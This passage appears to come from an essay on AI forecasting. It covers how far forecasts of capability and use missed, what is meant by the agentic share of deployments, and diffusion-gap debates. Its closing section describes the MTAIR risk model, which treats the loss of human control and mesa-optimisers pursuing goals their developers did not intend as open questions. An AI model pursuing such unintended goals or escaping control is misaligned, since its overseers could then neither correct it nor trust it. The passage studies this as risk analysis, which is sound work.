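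Forecasts of what AI could do were far too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted on a Forecasting Research Institute panel that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so less than two years after the survey.

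Predictions about use were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

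This pattern suggests that forecasts of the agentic share are more likely to be too low than too high, but will probably miss by less than forecasts of test scores did. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few questions over a period when progress happened to speed up. Raising forecasts to correct for this would have helped in 2025 but could overshoot in 2027. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

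Todd blames two mistakes. One was to guess halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster rate seen since 2024, when the faster rate continued. The other was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than a rise from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the beginning of an S-curve makes the same mistake. In the research example above, it could lead a forecaster to expect 51% instead of 92%.

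Some forecasts about agents have been too early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts that prediction as missed. The site found that only one of five settled forecasts came true, but it selects the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most. By August 2026 agents were leading a quarter of the research work at Anthropic, so Altman's forecast looks premature rather than wrong, which is consistent with Todd's rule for company leaders.

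The panel's question about work tasks is close to a question about the agentic share, but it doesn't measure that share. A task counts whether a person consulted a chatbot or an agent did the work, so the figure could double while the agentic share stayed the same. A question about the agentic share would have to specify the denominator, what counts as an agent, the group of users and the data source that will settle it. For example, forecasters could easily settle a question about the agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens in August 2027, provided OpenRouter did not change its classification again. Settling a question about the agentic share of consequential decisions would require data that nobody has started collecting.

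### Fast models and slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the day the AI Futures Project released its new dates. Like the AI Futures Project, they expect models to keep improving quickly, but they think that human and organisational change will determine how fast society transforms. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but testing a drug on patients still takes years. In an interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said the transformation would take decades.

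Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with the AI Futures Project about capability. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents had produced. They plan to repeat the test with better models, so this evidence could soon change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi takes a position between the two groups. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

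Neither group forecasts the agentic share of deployments, but each view implies something about it. If Lifland and colleagues are right, agents will do nearly all the research at the leading AI companies within about a year. A count of customers' deployments would barely change, because the companies run these agents internally. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, most companies will keep people in charge of important decisions long after agents could make them. The agentic share of consequential decisions would then rise slowly, and the deployment overhang would grow as the models improved.

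Both forecasts can be largely right, because they mostly describe different places. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates the arrival of a capability from its spread, and defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. By its estimate, the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, though AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

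If AI able to do all white-collar work arrives at the end of 2027, a ten-year gap would put the halfway point for knowledge work at the end of 2037, and a three-year gap at the end of 2030. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's dates and still expect agents to remain a minority in most offices for another decade.

The main disagreement is over whether very capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption. It might rewrite a company's old software, teach the staff to supervise it and prepare the paperwork for regulators. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles technological determinism, and argue that this view often leaves out how organisations and regulation work. The essay on the diffusion gap allows for either outcome, since an AI could become extremely good at spreading its own use or could fail to get past the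 rules.

The usage data give each side some support. The smooth growth in Claude Code's longest unsupervised stretches suggests that users' habits determine how quickly agentic use grows, but the number of Codex users has grown much faster than organisations usually change. Programmers were the first users of both products, and they can adopt new software more easily than a hospital or a bank.

### Uncertain agency in a model of risk

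A risk model can include such disagreements without resolving them. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main disputes about catastrophic risk from AI and how the answers affect one another. The project built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and its software lets users assign probabilities to the uncertain points.

The model treats agency as uncertain. The part on how capabilities might advance includes the possibility that high-level intelligence will be distributed and non-agentic, as it could be in a world like Drexler's, made up of many separate services. Another part covers whether training will produce "mesa-optimisers", systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one their developers intended. The model also covers how safety research might help and how people could lose control.

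In a simplified version, let q be the probability that advanced AI turns out to be mainly agentic, and let r₁ and r₂ be the risks of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. The total risk is

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂.

In this formula, q is a degree of belief about the whole world, whereas the agentic share in the similar straight-line formula for a mix of agents and tools is a fraction of deployments. Setting q at 60% is therefore different from forecasting that 60% of deployments will be agents. For example, someone with that q might expect a share of 90% if agents win and 15% if tools do. Weighted by q, these average to 60%, but the person doesn't expect a 60% share in either case.

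The distinction matters whenever risk does not rise linearly with the agentic share. Suppose two equally credible forecasters expect agentic shares of 40% and 80%. In the earlier contagion example, the average outbreak would affect five agents at 40% and 330,000 at 80%, so the expected size is about 165,000. A regulator who first averaged the forecasts to 60% would calculate an outbreak of only 59,000 agents, underestimating the expected size by nearly two thirds.
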